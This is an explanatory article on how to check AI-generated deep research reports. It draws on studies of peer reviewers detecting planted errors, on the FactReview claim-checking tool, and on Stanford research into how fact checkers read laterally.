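# How to check AI-generated research reports as their number grows

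## What a reviewer of an AI research report has to check

An AI research report is a long, cited document that an AI system writes after searching many sources. Google released a tool for making such reports, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity brought out their own in 2025, and "deep research" has stuck as the common name for the activity. People order these reports for market analyses, policy briefs, literature reviews and plenty of private questions. The text arrives within minutes, looks finished, and contains dozens or hundreds of claims, many with a link alongside. (A claim is one statement that someone can check, usually a sentence.)

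Someone who plans to rely on a report can check it by reading it carefully or by leaving it, sometimes after only a few lines, to look at other sources. These methods catch different mistakes. A person with one report and a free week can use both, but a person with forty reports has to decide how to divide their time between them.

### How a system makes a report, and what arrives

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides the work into four parts. The system plans by breaking the user's question into smaller queries. It may write them all at once, or one at a time so that each can build on the results of the last. It gathers material by calling a search engine, opening pages and filtering the results. It keeps a working memory of its findings, which it revises and prunes as it works. Then it writes the answer and attaches citations.

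Researching a report can involve reading hundreds of live web sources, according to *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI research systems. Some sources may be private. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* explains how users can add their own Gmail or Drive as a source, and a reviewer other than that user may be unable to open what the report cites.

Earlier programs for writing literature surveys run each stage only once, so an error in the search or the outline carries through to the final text, according to *SurveyWeave* (2026), which presents a newer program of this type. Shi and colleagues similarly object to planning all the queries at once, because nothing found later can correct the plan. Newer systems go back and search again, and some involve the user. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a Google product whose users can review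 and change the plan before the search begins. These changes may well help, but a reviewer can seldom tell from the finished text whether a search went wrong or whether the system repaired it.

Report formats vary by product, and Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, is a well-documented case. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes its reports as a series of collapsible sections, each with a one-sentence summary and a body full of citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with a link to the paper and the excerpts meant to support the surrounding text. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that the reports ran from 1,500 to 4,000 words, with a median of 78 in-text citations in one batch and 74 in another, many of them to the same papers.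 The reader sees only the papers that the report cites, and their number was unrelated to the number of relevant papers that the search found, which suggests that the system still adds and drops papers while it writes.

Counting citations also understates the reviewer's work, because one sentence can hold several statements. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another test of these systems, split the text into the smallest statements that could be checked separately and found about seven per paragraph.

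### One claim through four checks

Suppose a city housing office asks for a report on lowering its tenants' heating bills, and the report contains this sentence: "Smart thermostats cut household gas use by 12 percent." A link leads to the 2019 evaluation of a pilot scheme. (The sentence is an invention, and so are the pilot and every figure in the example.)

The reviewer starts by reading the sentence in its context. Judging a document from its own text, by its logic, numbers, consistency and tone, is called close reading. Two paragraphs down, the report puts the saving at $120 for a household that spends $1,000 a year on gas. That is 12 percent, as the sentence claims, and nothing else in the report conflicts with it. If the report had put the saving at $200, the reviewer would have caught the error from the text alone. Close reading also raises the question of what the 12 percent is measured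 against, but can't answer it.

Tone deserves the least weight of these. Han and colleagues had an AI judge score reports out of ten, with guidance from specialists on each topic. The five deep research systems they tested, all running on models from 2025 or earlier, scored between 7.1 and 7.7 for format and style, but only between 4.6 and 5.4 for the soundness of the analysis. These systems produce polish more dependably than anything else, so a reviewer can infer little from it about the rest of the report. Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they asked AI models to give reports a single overall grade. Once a model had reached a favorable verdict, it rarely examined the details, and it missed errors. To judge consistency, they instead had the models look for specific mistakes and count them. They observed the problem in AI models, but the same approach would probably help a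 tired human reader too.

Next the reviewer opens the link. The evaluation exists, and its title and date match the reference, which shows little more than that the source wasn't invented. So the reviewer searches the document for the supporting passage and finds, on page 31, that gas use in the participating homes fell by 12 percent over the first winter. Source tracing means opening the source a claim cites and finding the passage meant to support it. It is easy to stop before looking for the passage, because a real document on the right topic makes a citation look sound even if the figure isn't in it.

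Before finishing the evaluation, the reviewer can search for its publisher, which turns out to be an association of thermostat manufacturers. This is called lateral reading, which means leaving a document early to see what other sources say about it, its author or its claims. When reviewing an AI research report, it is worth looking up the authors and publishers of the documents the report cites. Looking up the AI program that wrote the report tells the reviewer very little about any particular sentence.

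The remaining check, corroboration, is to look for evidence on thermostats in sources the report does not cite. The reviewer finds a later trial that compared homes with and without the devices over three winters and measured a saving of 3 percent. The pilot had no comparison group, and its one winter was mild. So the claim passed both close reading and source tracing but is off by a factor of four.

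Lateral reading and corroboration overlap. The first is about when to leave the page and the second is about what to look for after leaving, so a reviewer who leaves the report at the thermostat sentence to search for other trials is doing both.

### Why a supported claim can still be false

Many automatic checkers do only source tracing, which tests whether the cited page supports the sentence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims from AI research reports. They object that source tracing confuses support from one text with support from the science as a whole. The cited source may be outdated or disputed by other researchers, or the system may have picked it because it agreed with the point.

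An older collection of scientific claims contains an example of an outdated source. The claim was that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the study behind it found no increase. Later studies followed patients for longer, measured their total exposure to the drugs, and reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. The older result may well still hold for the acute events it counted, but a report that now cited it as proof that the drugs are safe for the heart would mislead readers, even though the study is real.

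In another case, from a real AI research report, the cited source was wrong. The report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. The paper it cited did contain that statement, but as a description of someone else's work. An AI checker passed the claim. A specialist then checked the original work and found that it used existing models as judges and trained no such model.

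A true statement can also have the wrong citation. When a reviewer can't trace a statement to its cited source, the reference is bad, but the statement may still be true.

Huang and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They count a sentence as supported only if the evidence covers every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. A search for contrary evidence can never be complete, so in practice a claim counts as supported when the evidence the reviewer consulted bears it out. How much that finding is worth depends on how much evidence the reviewer consulted. Source tracing is still a useful first test because it takes little effort, has a definite end and quickly exposes invented references.

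It needs a citation to start from, though, and many claims have none. Han and colleagues sort claims by this feature. Some carry their own citation. Others have none, but rest on a citation elsewhere in the report. A further group has no identifiable support at all. To deal with the claims that borrow their support, Han and colleagues collect the citations that a sentence $s$ inherits from earlier sentences:

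$$V(s) = C(s) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s)} C(k)$$

Here $C(s)$ is the set of citations attached to the sentence, $R(s)$ is the set of earlier sentences its meaning depends on, and $V(s)$ is everything a checker should open. The $120 saving in the housing report has no link of its own, so $C(s)$ is empty. But it depends on the thermostat sentence, so it inherits the pilot evaluation and any flaws in it. When $V(s)$ is also empty, the reviewer has no source to trace and must rely on corroboration and close reading. Headings, statements of intent and plain opinions don't need source tracing or corroboration, because they assert nothing that evidence could settle.

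### Three kinds of error, and what is missing

Huang and colleagues group errors by the stage of research at which they arise. Some of their examples come from real reports, and others are errors they planted in a text to measure how many of them reviewers catch.

In a collection error, the cited source does not exist or is not the source of the statement. One report stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75 percent of American participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, with completion due in December 2025, and the press release that the report cited did not mention it. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the figure was plausible to anyone who knew the field. Such a reader would not have caught the error by reading the report closely, but opening the press release was enough to reveal it. Huang and colleagues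 planted a collection error that is harder to see. They took a sentence that credited one finding to each of two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil, and swapped the names. Both papers are real and on the topic, so a reviewer who only confirms that the references exist will pass the sentence.

In an analysis error, the system uses the right source but misreads it or combines it wrongly with something else. One report on language learners gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions, such as hope and enjoyment, and engagement in class, and added that anxiety reduced participation. The number was correct, but the study had measured "achievement emotions" as a single quantity, without separating pleasant ones from unpleasant ones. A reviewer might find 0.798 in the paper and stop there, but to catch the error they also have to check what the study measured.

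A generalization error stretches a sound finding by dropping a qualifier or applying the result to people and places that nobody studied. In one planted example, the original sentence listed persistence, motivation and age among several factors associated with better listening scores in 245 users of the language app Duolingo. The altered sentence presented persistence as the main factor and the others as having little influence. A reviewer can catch this change by comparing the sentence with its source. Other claims need a wider check. One real report called reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. No single study can establish that, so the specialist had to go through recent reviews of the field, found no agreement in them, and marked the claim inconclusive.

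An omission may leave no faulty sentence to find. Huang and colleagues list one form of omission among the collection errors, in which a report cites a trial and ignores a larger analysis that contradicts it. Corroboration can uncover that, since a search on the claim should bring up the larger analysis. But suppose the housing report covers thermostats, boilers and windows and never mentions loft insulation. Checking every claim in the report will not reveal this gap. The claims could all be true and well sourced, and the office would still spend its money badly.

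To notice an omission, the reviewer needs an idea of what the report should contain. Wang and colleagues break each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For a request about the American market for business AI services, one item asks whether the report gives the market's size for both 2024 and 2025. Such a checklist takes little work, but it covers only what the request mentioned, so it would miss the lofts, which the housing office never mentioned. Han and colleagues had a specialist write down, for each task, the content that an adequate report would include. This catches more omissions but takes up a specialist's time. They also found that the reports often failed to state what they covered and what they left out, so the reviewer cannot rely on finding omissions disclosed in the text.

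### Reports multiply and reviewing hours do not

There are few public figures on how many of these reports people request. Haddad and colleagues logged 258,935 queries to Asta's two tools between February and August 2025, from users who had agreed to share their data, and knew of no earlier public dataset of its kind. Only one of the two tools writes full reports; the other returns a ranked list of papers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The study covers ChatGPT use in general and does not count reports separately.

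The time and money needed to produce one more report are easier to estimate. Asta's report-writing tool takes a median of 129 seconds. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a documentation page for programmers, allows several minutes per task and has the work run in the background. *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that one user's bill was too high, at around $200 a day for some 80 research runs, or about $2.50 each. Haas and Tadepalli suggest a job that runs automatically every night to have a batch of exhaustive company investigations ready for a team of analysts by morning.

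Analysts don't get more working hours as the number of reports grows. In a trial run, Huang and colleagues found that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable claims and that a difficult claim can take hours to resolve, even for someone with the right training. They gave up on checking every claim and had their specialists check a sample, weighted toward the claims that mattered most to each report's conclusions and those most likely to be wrong.

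## Peer reviewers reading papers, alone and with a claim-checking tool

Scientific journals relied on close reading long before AI research reports existed. In peer review, an editor sends a submitted paper to a few specialists, who read it, list its faults and advise on whether to publish it. An editor who gets back a list of three faults can't tell whether the paper had three or thirty. In the 1990s some medical journals got around this by planting errors in a paper before sending it out. The share of the errors present that a reviewer finds is called the detection rate:

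$$D = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{errors present}}$$

With planted errors the editor knows both numbers, at least for the errors that the editor put there.

### Papers with planted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. With the authors' permission, they added eight weaknesses to it and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody spotted more than five and that 16 percent spotted none.

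Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch more when they have to sign their reports, or when they can't see who wrote the paper. Neither made a difference. According to their abstract for the 1997 Peer Review Congress, one group received the paper as an ordinary submission and did not know it was part of a study. That group did about as well as the others, so the low scores probably don't come from reviewers trying less hard because they knew it was an exercise.

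In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) tested reviewers with a fake paper written from scratch. It described a trial of the heart drug propranolol for migraine and contained ten major and thirteen minor errors. The 203 reviewers who responded, all from the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, found about a third of the major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. The paper contained both the results and the conclusions, so reviewers should have been able to catch this error by reading closely.

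The largest of these studies also tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, disguised three published trials about ways of organizing clinical work and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part. After they had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. The reviewers received the other two papers over the next several months. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on predatory publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper.

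| Study | Reviews of each paper | Errors planted | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 3.4 | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, three papers | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 | 29%, 30% and 33% |

The averages in the last row come from a second article on the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), which also breaks the errors down by type. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, meaning that patients were not assigned to groups by chance. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues especially warn editors against expecting reviewers to catch errors about a study's context, which makes sense because much of that context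 is not in the paper.

Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, while the control group found 2.13. On the third paper, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The gap shrank because the control group improved more than the trained groups, though the papers may have differed in difficulty. Even the best group still missed more than five of the nine errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled this trial with three others, covering 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training, mentoring or feedback on the quality of reviews. The trials' results varied and the pooled estimate is imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

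Lack of time is not an obvious excuse. Schroter's reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper whether or not they had received training.

Schroter and colleagues suggest a better excuse, which is that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors, or stopped writing them down, once they had enough to condemn the paper. A reviewer advises an editor on whether to publish, and one fatal flaw can settle that. The published rates may therefore understate what reviewers could find if asked to list every error. Someone who checks an AI research report in order to use parts of it has to keep going after the first fatal flaw. But stopping early can't explain most of the missed errors, because the reviewers who did not reject the papers had no reason to stop early and still found fewer errors than those who did. In Baxt's study, the 15 reviewers who wanted to accept the fake paper found 17 percent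 of its major errors, compared with 39 percent for the 117 who wanted to reject it.

These tests also didn't measure close reading alone, because reviewers were free to look elsewhere. Some of Schroter's reviewers searched the literature and found that the test papers came from articles already in print. A few took publication as a sign that the work must be good, while others realized that someone had tampered with the text and read it more closely. The usefulness of the search depended on what the reviewer did with the result, since comparing the two versions would have shown where the text had changed.

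The choice of reviewer matters more than a day of training. Callaham and colleagues (1998), who also used a fictitious manuscript, found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. Reviewers' acceptance recommendation rates poorly predicted their ability to find flaws, as did how often their advice matched the decision on the paper. An organization that wants to know which of its people review well therefore has to read their reviews or test them with planted errors.

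Adding reviewers also helps. If three reviewers each find 30 percent of the errors independently, together they find $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 percent. In practice they find fewer, because reviewers tend to catch the same conspicuous errors, such as biased randomization, and miss the same obscure ones.

### What a reader can find without leaving the page

Close reading is still useful. It needs no outside source, so it works even when a report cites documents behind a paywall or in somebody's private email. It can expose a total that does not match its parts, a summary that disagrees with the body, a study design that can't answer the question, or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence supports. Some of what it finds is certain. If a report gives two different figures for the same quantity, even a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject can tell that at least one is wrong.

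Contradictions are also a warning about the rest of a document. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* found significantly more internal discrepancies in the retracted reports. The researchers think scientists from outside a field could spot these and raise an early alarm. They don't propose a cutoff, because many unretracted reports also contain discrepancies. A quick pass for contradictions could still help someone with forty AI research reports decide which to check first, although no one has shown that the pattern found in clinical trials also holds for AI reports.

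One reason for doubt is that a scientific paper describes its own methods, while an AI research report mostly repeats other people's results, often in one sentence each. Schroter's reviewers could see from the paper that the randomization was biased. In the housing example, a reader could learn that the pilot had no comparison group only from the pilot evaluation itself. Readers of an AI report will therefore seldom have the chance to catch the fault that peer reviewers catch most often.

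*(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on misprinted statistics, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or computer code behind an analysis, and wouldn't realistically have time to go through them. If a paper misprints a risk as 1.70 times as high instead of 1.07, the sentence still makes sense. A paper may give dozens of such estimates, and a later policy analysis may use any of them.

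How carefully people read a document also depends on what it concludes. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the science editors' association EASE, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers at two orthopedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions were identical except that one had a positive main finding and the other found no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that found no difference, and gave higher marks for methods to the positive one. People will probably read an AI report less critically when it gives the answer they hoped for.

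### How FactReview checks a paper

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, built an AI tool that breaks a research paper into claims and looks for evidence on each. It handles papers by both human and AI authors, and AI systems had generated 52 of the 300 papers in its main test.

The tool first works from the paper alone. A language model reads the full text and lists every claim that someone could verify separately, splitting a sentence when its parts need different evidence. The tool checks that its quotations appear in the paper and marks the claims central to the paper's main contribution. It also looks up each reference in scholarly databases, warns that a reference with no match may be invented, and flags retracted papers and wrong authors or dates.

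Next, four AI agents each check the types of claims they are designed for. The first searches the literature, including work the paper does not cite, to see whether an idea presented as new has appeared before. It also checks whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it, so it does both corroboration and source tracing. The second redoes the mathematical derivations and looks for skipped steps and unstated assumptions. The third compares the released code with the description in the paper. The fourth checks whether each conclusion is backed by an experiment and whether the experimental comparisons are fair.

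Some claims need a fresh run of the authors' program. For these, FactReview writes a plan, the user approves the cost, and an agent runs the code in an isolated environment. If the run fails, the agent may fix file paths or software versions in up to three rounds of repair, but it may not touch the experiment. A completed run can still be irrelevant, so the tool accepts the output $o$ as evidence on a claim $c$ only if

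$$(d_o, m_o, \theta_o) = (d_c, m_c, \theta_c)$$

where $d$ is the dataset, $m$ the measure and $\theta$ the model under test. All three have to be the ones the paper used for that claim.

The tool then gives each claim one of four labels. A claim is Supported if the evidence is sufficient and Unverified if the evidence is too thin for a verdict. It is Flawed if no reasonable explanation from the authors would rescue it, and Questioned if the authors might be able to explain the problem or the evidence is evenly split. At the standard setting, the tool can label a claim Supported only if at least two thirds of the checks that apply to it find sufficient support and no contradiction remains unresolved. The reviewer receives the claims with the flawed ones first, each linked to its evidence. The tool does not advise on whether to accept the paper.

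A language model judges each piece of evidence, and an ordinary program then applies the rules that turn those judgments into a label. When Yue and colleagues had a language model do that last step too, with the same evidence and the complete rules, the share of faulty claims labeled Supported rose from 6.8 to 12.4 percent. Someone who collects good evidence can still approve a faulty claim at the last step, and a fixed rule seems to guard against that.

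FactReview extracted 116 claims from one of the test papers, which presented a system that generates three-dimensional city scenes from a written instruction. The paper credited most of the image quality to the system's language model, but in its own results, removing the language model worsened the error score by 4.49 points, while removing the texture enhancement worsened it by 15.38. Any careful reader could have caught this from the paper alone, but finding a second problem required running the code. FactReview gave the system the same scene twice, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the textures. FactReview therefore labeled the paper's claim that users control the result through text "Questioned".

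Code runs like this one were rare. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code available, and only 8 of those yielded a run that counted as evidence. The literature search helped far more. Removing it lowered the share of faulty claims that the tool flagged by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check did. Removing the check on experimental design, which relies mainly on the paper itself, nearly doubled the share of faulty claims that the tool rated Supported, from 6.8 to 12.7 percent. These results come from software rather than human reviewers, but they suggest that reading the paper and consulting outside sources each catch errors that the other misses.

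### The assistance study

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the tool helps human reviewers. They recruited ten master's and PhD students who had reviewed papers before, a less experienced group than the BMJ's reviewers. In a preliminary stage, the students read papers without any AI output, listed the claims and judged them. They labeled 53.6 percent of the claims they listed Unverified, meaning they couldn't tell from reading whether those claims held up.

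The main comparison used 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper: one alone, one with a report from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview. Each student worked under all three conditions, on different papers. The researchers generated the AI reports beforehand and timed each student from opening the paper to submitting the review, including the time spent reading the report.

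| Condition | Issues found per paper | Minutes per paper | Issues found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.6 | 95.6 | 3.5 |
| With Codex | 7.1 | 33.7 | 12.6 |
| With FactReview | 9.4 | 24.8 | 22.7 |

Yue and colleagues report a 74.1 percent time saving, from 95.6 to 24.8 minutes. A general-purpose agent provided most of that saving but less than half of the gain in the number of issues.

An issue is a claim that annotators had marked Flawed or Questioned in a reference list for each paper. Students had to back each finding with a place in the paper or with outside evidence. Judges who did not know which help the student had received then matched the findings to the list, counting repeated descriptions of the same issue once. The issues were confirmed in the sense that someone had examined each one beforehand, but not all were errors, because the authors might still be able to defend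 a Questioned claim.

The list may also favor the tool somewhat, because FactReview's software proposed the first set of claims. Annotators then deleted invalid claims, added missing ones and assigned the labels. Students got no credit for sound objections that were not on the list. The scoring also did not penalize unsound objections, so a higher count does not mean a more accurate review. In a separate exercise, students looked at FactReview findings that human reviewers had not made. They accepted 84.6 percent and rejected or could not settle the rest.

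The fully annotated papers contained about 120 claims each, so no student could have read one closely and also gone through the tool's report in 25 minutes. Most likely they worked down the report and confirmed what it flagged. That is a sensible use of the time, but students who work this way can miss whatever the tool missed. Yue and colleagues found that FactReview missed 23 percent of the confirmed issues in reviews that students had written alone.

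### Why a count of issues gives no detection rate

The 9.4 issues are a numerator without a denominator. Godlee's reviewers found two weaknesses out of eight, so they missed six. A student who finds 9.4 issues in a paper with 10 has done superbly, and one who finds 9.4 in a paper with 50 has missed most of them. Yue and colleagues do not give the number of listed issues in the 36 papers. Even a full list would contain only the problems that the annotators noticed, whereas someone who plants eight errors knows that there are eight. (Planted errors have a weakness of their own, since the rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.)

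The comparison between conditions is still valid, because the same papers appear in all three. Students with FactReview found 1.7 times as many listed issues as students without it, and this ratio does not depend on the total.

The published counts also give a rough upper limit on the share of listed issues that students found. The reference lists for all 300 papers contain 3,050 claims marked Flawed or Questioned. Annotators assessed only selected claims in 240 of the papers, and those papers account for at most 1,683 of the marked claims. The 60 fully annotated papers must therefore contain at least 1,367, or about 23 per paper. The 36 papers in the study came from these 60. If the 36 are typical of the 60, students working alone found at most about 25 percent of the listed issues, and students with FactReview found at most about 41 percent.

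FactReview itself flagged 77 percent of the listed issues in the 60 papers, or at least 17 per paper. On the same assumption, students who were given its report submitted at most a little over half of its correct findings. Perhaps they thought the others were too minor for a review, weren't convinced by them, or didn't read that far. Planting a few known errors in each paper, as Huang and colleagues did with AI research reports, would have made it easier to tell how many real problems the students noticed but left out.

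## Fact checkers, historians and students judging unfamiliar websites

The BMJ's reviewers were free to look things up, but the experimenters had little more than the finished reviews to go by. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew and their colleagues at Stanford University watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud, and recorded every screen. The idea of reading laterally comes from this research. Wineburg and McGrew had already described the idea for teachers in *Why Students Can't Google Their Way to the Truth* (2016).

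The participants were ten fact checkers at well-regarded news and fact-checking organizations, ten historians with PhDs and college posts, and 25 first-year undergraduates at Stanford, which had rejected 95 percent of that year's applicants. The researchers expected all three groups to be good at judging unfamiliar websites, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*. Historians in particular judge documents for a living, and begin by asking who wrote them and why.

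Each session lasted about 45 minutes and contained six tasks, three of which the paper describes in detail. Participants could click on links, open new tabs and search for anything they liked, and the researchers kept reminding them to do what they normally would.

### Two organizations of pediatricians

One task used two articles about bullying, one from the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the other from that of the American College of Pediatricians. The names are almost the same, but the Academy had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal, while the College had perhaps 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. The College broke away in 2002 to protest the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advised schools not to build anti-bullying programs around any particular group of students, although research had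 found that gay, bisexual and transgender students are bullied more than their classmates.

Participants had up to five minutes for each site and then said which was more reliable. All ten fact checkers chose the Academy. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two. Of the 25 students, 15 chose the College and only five chose the Academy, and even those five learned little about how the two groups differed.

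### A policy website and a lawsuit

Another task began with an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site's "About" page calls it a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website mentioned that both were products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants had five minutes. Anyone who had not reached the institute's website by then got a hint that somebody else was paying for the page, and three more minutes to find out who.

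Most students needed the hint, because 80 percent of them had spent no time finding out who was behind the site. One had spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of state minimum wages, longer than he spent on the article.

In the lawsuit task, participants had to find a fact rather than judge a website. They read a short news story about *Vergara v. California*, in which nine school students challenged the state's teacher tenure rules, and then had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal bill of over $1 million. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who founded the group Students Matter. To get full marks, a participant had to find his name in an established outlet and confirm it in a second source.

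| Measure | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: score for describing the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Bullying: time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Minimum wage: score before the hint, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Minimum wage: found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
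| Minimum wage: time to find the firm | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit: score, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawsuit: time to name the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The slower groups look faster than they were because the times for leaving the College's page omit two historians and nine students who never left it, and the times for finding the firm include only the people who found it.

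The fact checkers were the most accurate throughout, but they were the slowest on the lawsuit task because they spent longer choosing sources and confirming the answer. Stanford News summed them up as "fastest and most accurate", which leaves out this exception on speed.

### The fact checkers' method, step by step

Before reading an unfamiliar page closely, the fact checkers found out what kind of page it was. Wineburg and McGrew call this taking bearings, after the hiker who checks a compass before setting off. One fact checker looked at the College's page for eight seconds, then searched for the organization's name on Google.

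Taking bearings usually meant leaving the page. The word "lateral" refers to the tabs that open across the top of the browser, as opposed to scrolling down a page. A second fact checker looked at the minimum-wage article for six seconds, then went through the "About" page to the institute's description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". About half a minute into the task, she was searching for the institute's name. She read very little of what she opened, and in a radio network's story on corporate lobbying she used the browser's find command to jump to the institute's name. Within a little over two minutes, she knew that a New York Times reporter had visited the institute's address and seen no sign that it had its own office.

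Click restraint means scanning the search results before choosing which one to open. On the lawsuit task, a third fact checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the addresses and text snippets on the results page. She skipped the first three results because they all belonged to Students Matter, and opened three news articles and a Wikipedia entry instead. A student gave the correct name, Welch, 16 seconds sooner than she did, but he took it from a site that a teachers' union had set up to oppose the lawsuit, and he never remarked on who ran the site.

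The fact checkers returned to the original page and read it closely once they knew what to look for. The one who had left the College's page after eight seconds read about the group on Wikipedia and came back just over a minute later. This time he stopped at the advice that schools should single out no group. He recognized it as a common way of alluding to gay students and students of color, and said he would never have known that from the article alone. An article in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan also describes reading the original page more closely only after looking at other sites.

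### Why careful readers trusted the wrong page

The College's article looked like a medical paper, with an abstract, short headings, a doctor's name at the top and a list of references. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the references, and one said she trusted the authors a little more because they were "citing real journals". Six of the ten references led to journal articles, and the others were an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group. Even if all ten had led to journal articles, those articles might not have supported the argument.

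Students gave similar reasons and also cited the logo, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements. One thought the .org address might mean a government subsidy.

Wineburg and McGrew attribute these judgments to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who use it judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The shortcut works fairly well when the resemblance is hard to fake, but almost any website can add a logo and a reference list. Wineburg and McGrew therefore criticize the checklists that many college libraries hand out, which ask whether a page names its author, lists its sources and avoids typing errors. A front group can pass all of those tests, and none of the fact checkers used a checklist.

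Professional habits could also get in the way. One historian spent nearly three minutes reading the original court brief to find out who funded the lawsuit. Going to the primary source is sound practice for writing a history of the case, but the brief never mentioned Welch.

### How far the result reaches

With ten people in two of the groups, one or two unusual participants can shift an average a good deal. Two historians left pages early and did about as well as the fact checkers, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that a larger sample might have produced different results. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the bullying result, where every fact checker got full marks and most students got none. The lawsuit result is weaker, and the only significant difference that the paper reports there is between fact checkers and students. (The paper also prints the same test statistic, 27.5, for the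 lawsuit scores and for the scores on the College, which is probably a copying slip, given how much closer together the lawsuit scores are.)

The choice of tasks favored people who leave the page. In both website tasks, the decisive fact was an organization's identity, which a search for its name would reveal. The tasks did not test whether people could spot bad data from an honest sponsor. The short time limits also favored quick methods. Wineburg and McGrew expect that everyone would have reached better conclusions with an hour per task, but they note that people seldom spend an hour on a website.

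The groups also differed in background knowledge. According to an article on the newspaper site HeraldNet, the historians struggled on subjects they knew little about, such as bullying and the minimum wage. The fact checkers weren't pediatricians or economists either, but their work had taught them which way different outlets lean and how companies push their pages up the search results. In *Internet or Archive?*, McGrew had historians, fact checkers and students investigate a contentious historical claim online, and both the historians and the fact checkers found efficient routes to reliable information.

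The groups also differed in search skill. One historian opened a new tab to investigate minimumwage.com, but she typed the name as two separate words without quotation marks and got results from the organization she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site. Leaving a page helps only if the reader then searches well, and a poor search can even strengthen a false belief.

An observational study can't separate the effect of the habit from the effects of everything else that makes someone a fact checker. To do that, researchers have to teach the habit to some people and not to others. In *Digital Literacy in an Age of AI*, Breakstone (2025) counts 14 studies of such teaching, with about 10,000 participants.

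The scoring limits the result, and this limitation matters more for AI reports. Participants got full marks on the minimum-wage task for discovering the public relations firm, even if they had checked none of the article's claims. The article's opening, reproduced in Breakstone's slides, gives the price of a Big Mac as $5.60 in Denmark and $4.80 in the United States, and credits the New York Times. The firm's involvement is a good reason to suspect that the article leaves things out, but it does not show that either price is wrong.

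### What carries over to an AI research report

A fact checker who has identified the College can apply the same judgment to its whole website. This shortcut doesn't work for an AI research report, which has no author whose reputation would settle whether to trust it. *Assess Content*, a University of Maryland course module for students, warns that AI output often mixes truth and fiction and that the usual check on the author's credibility no longer works.

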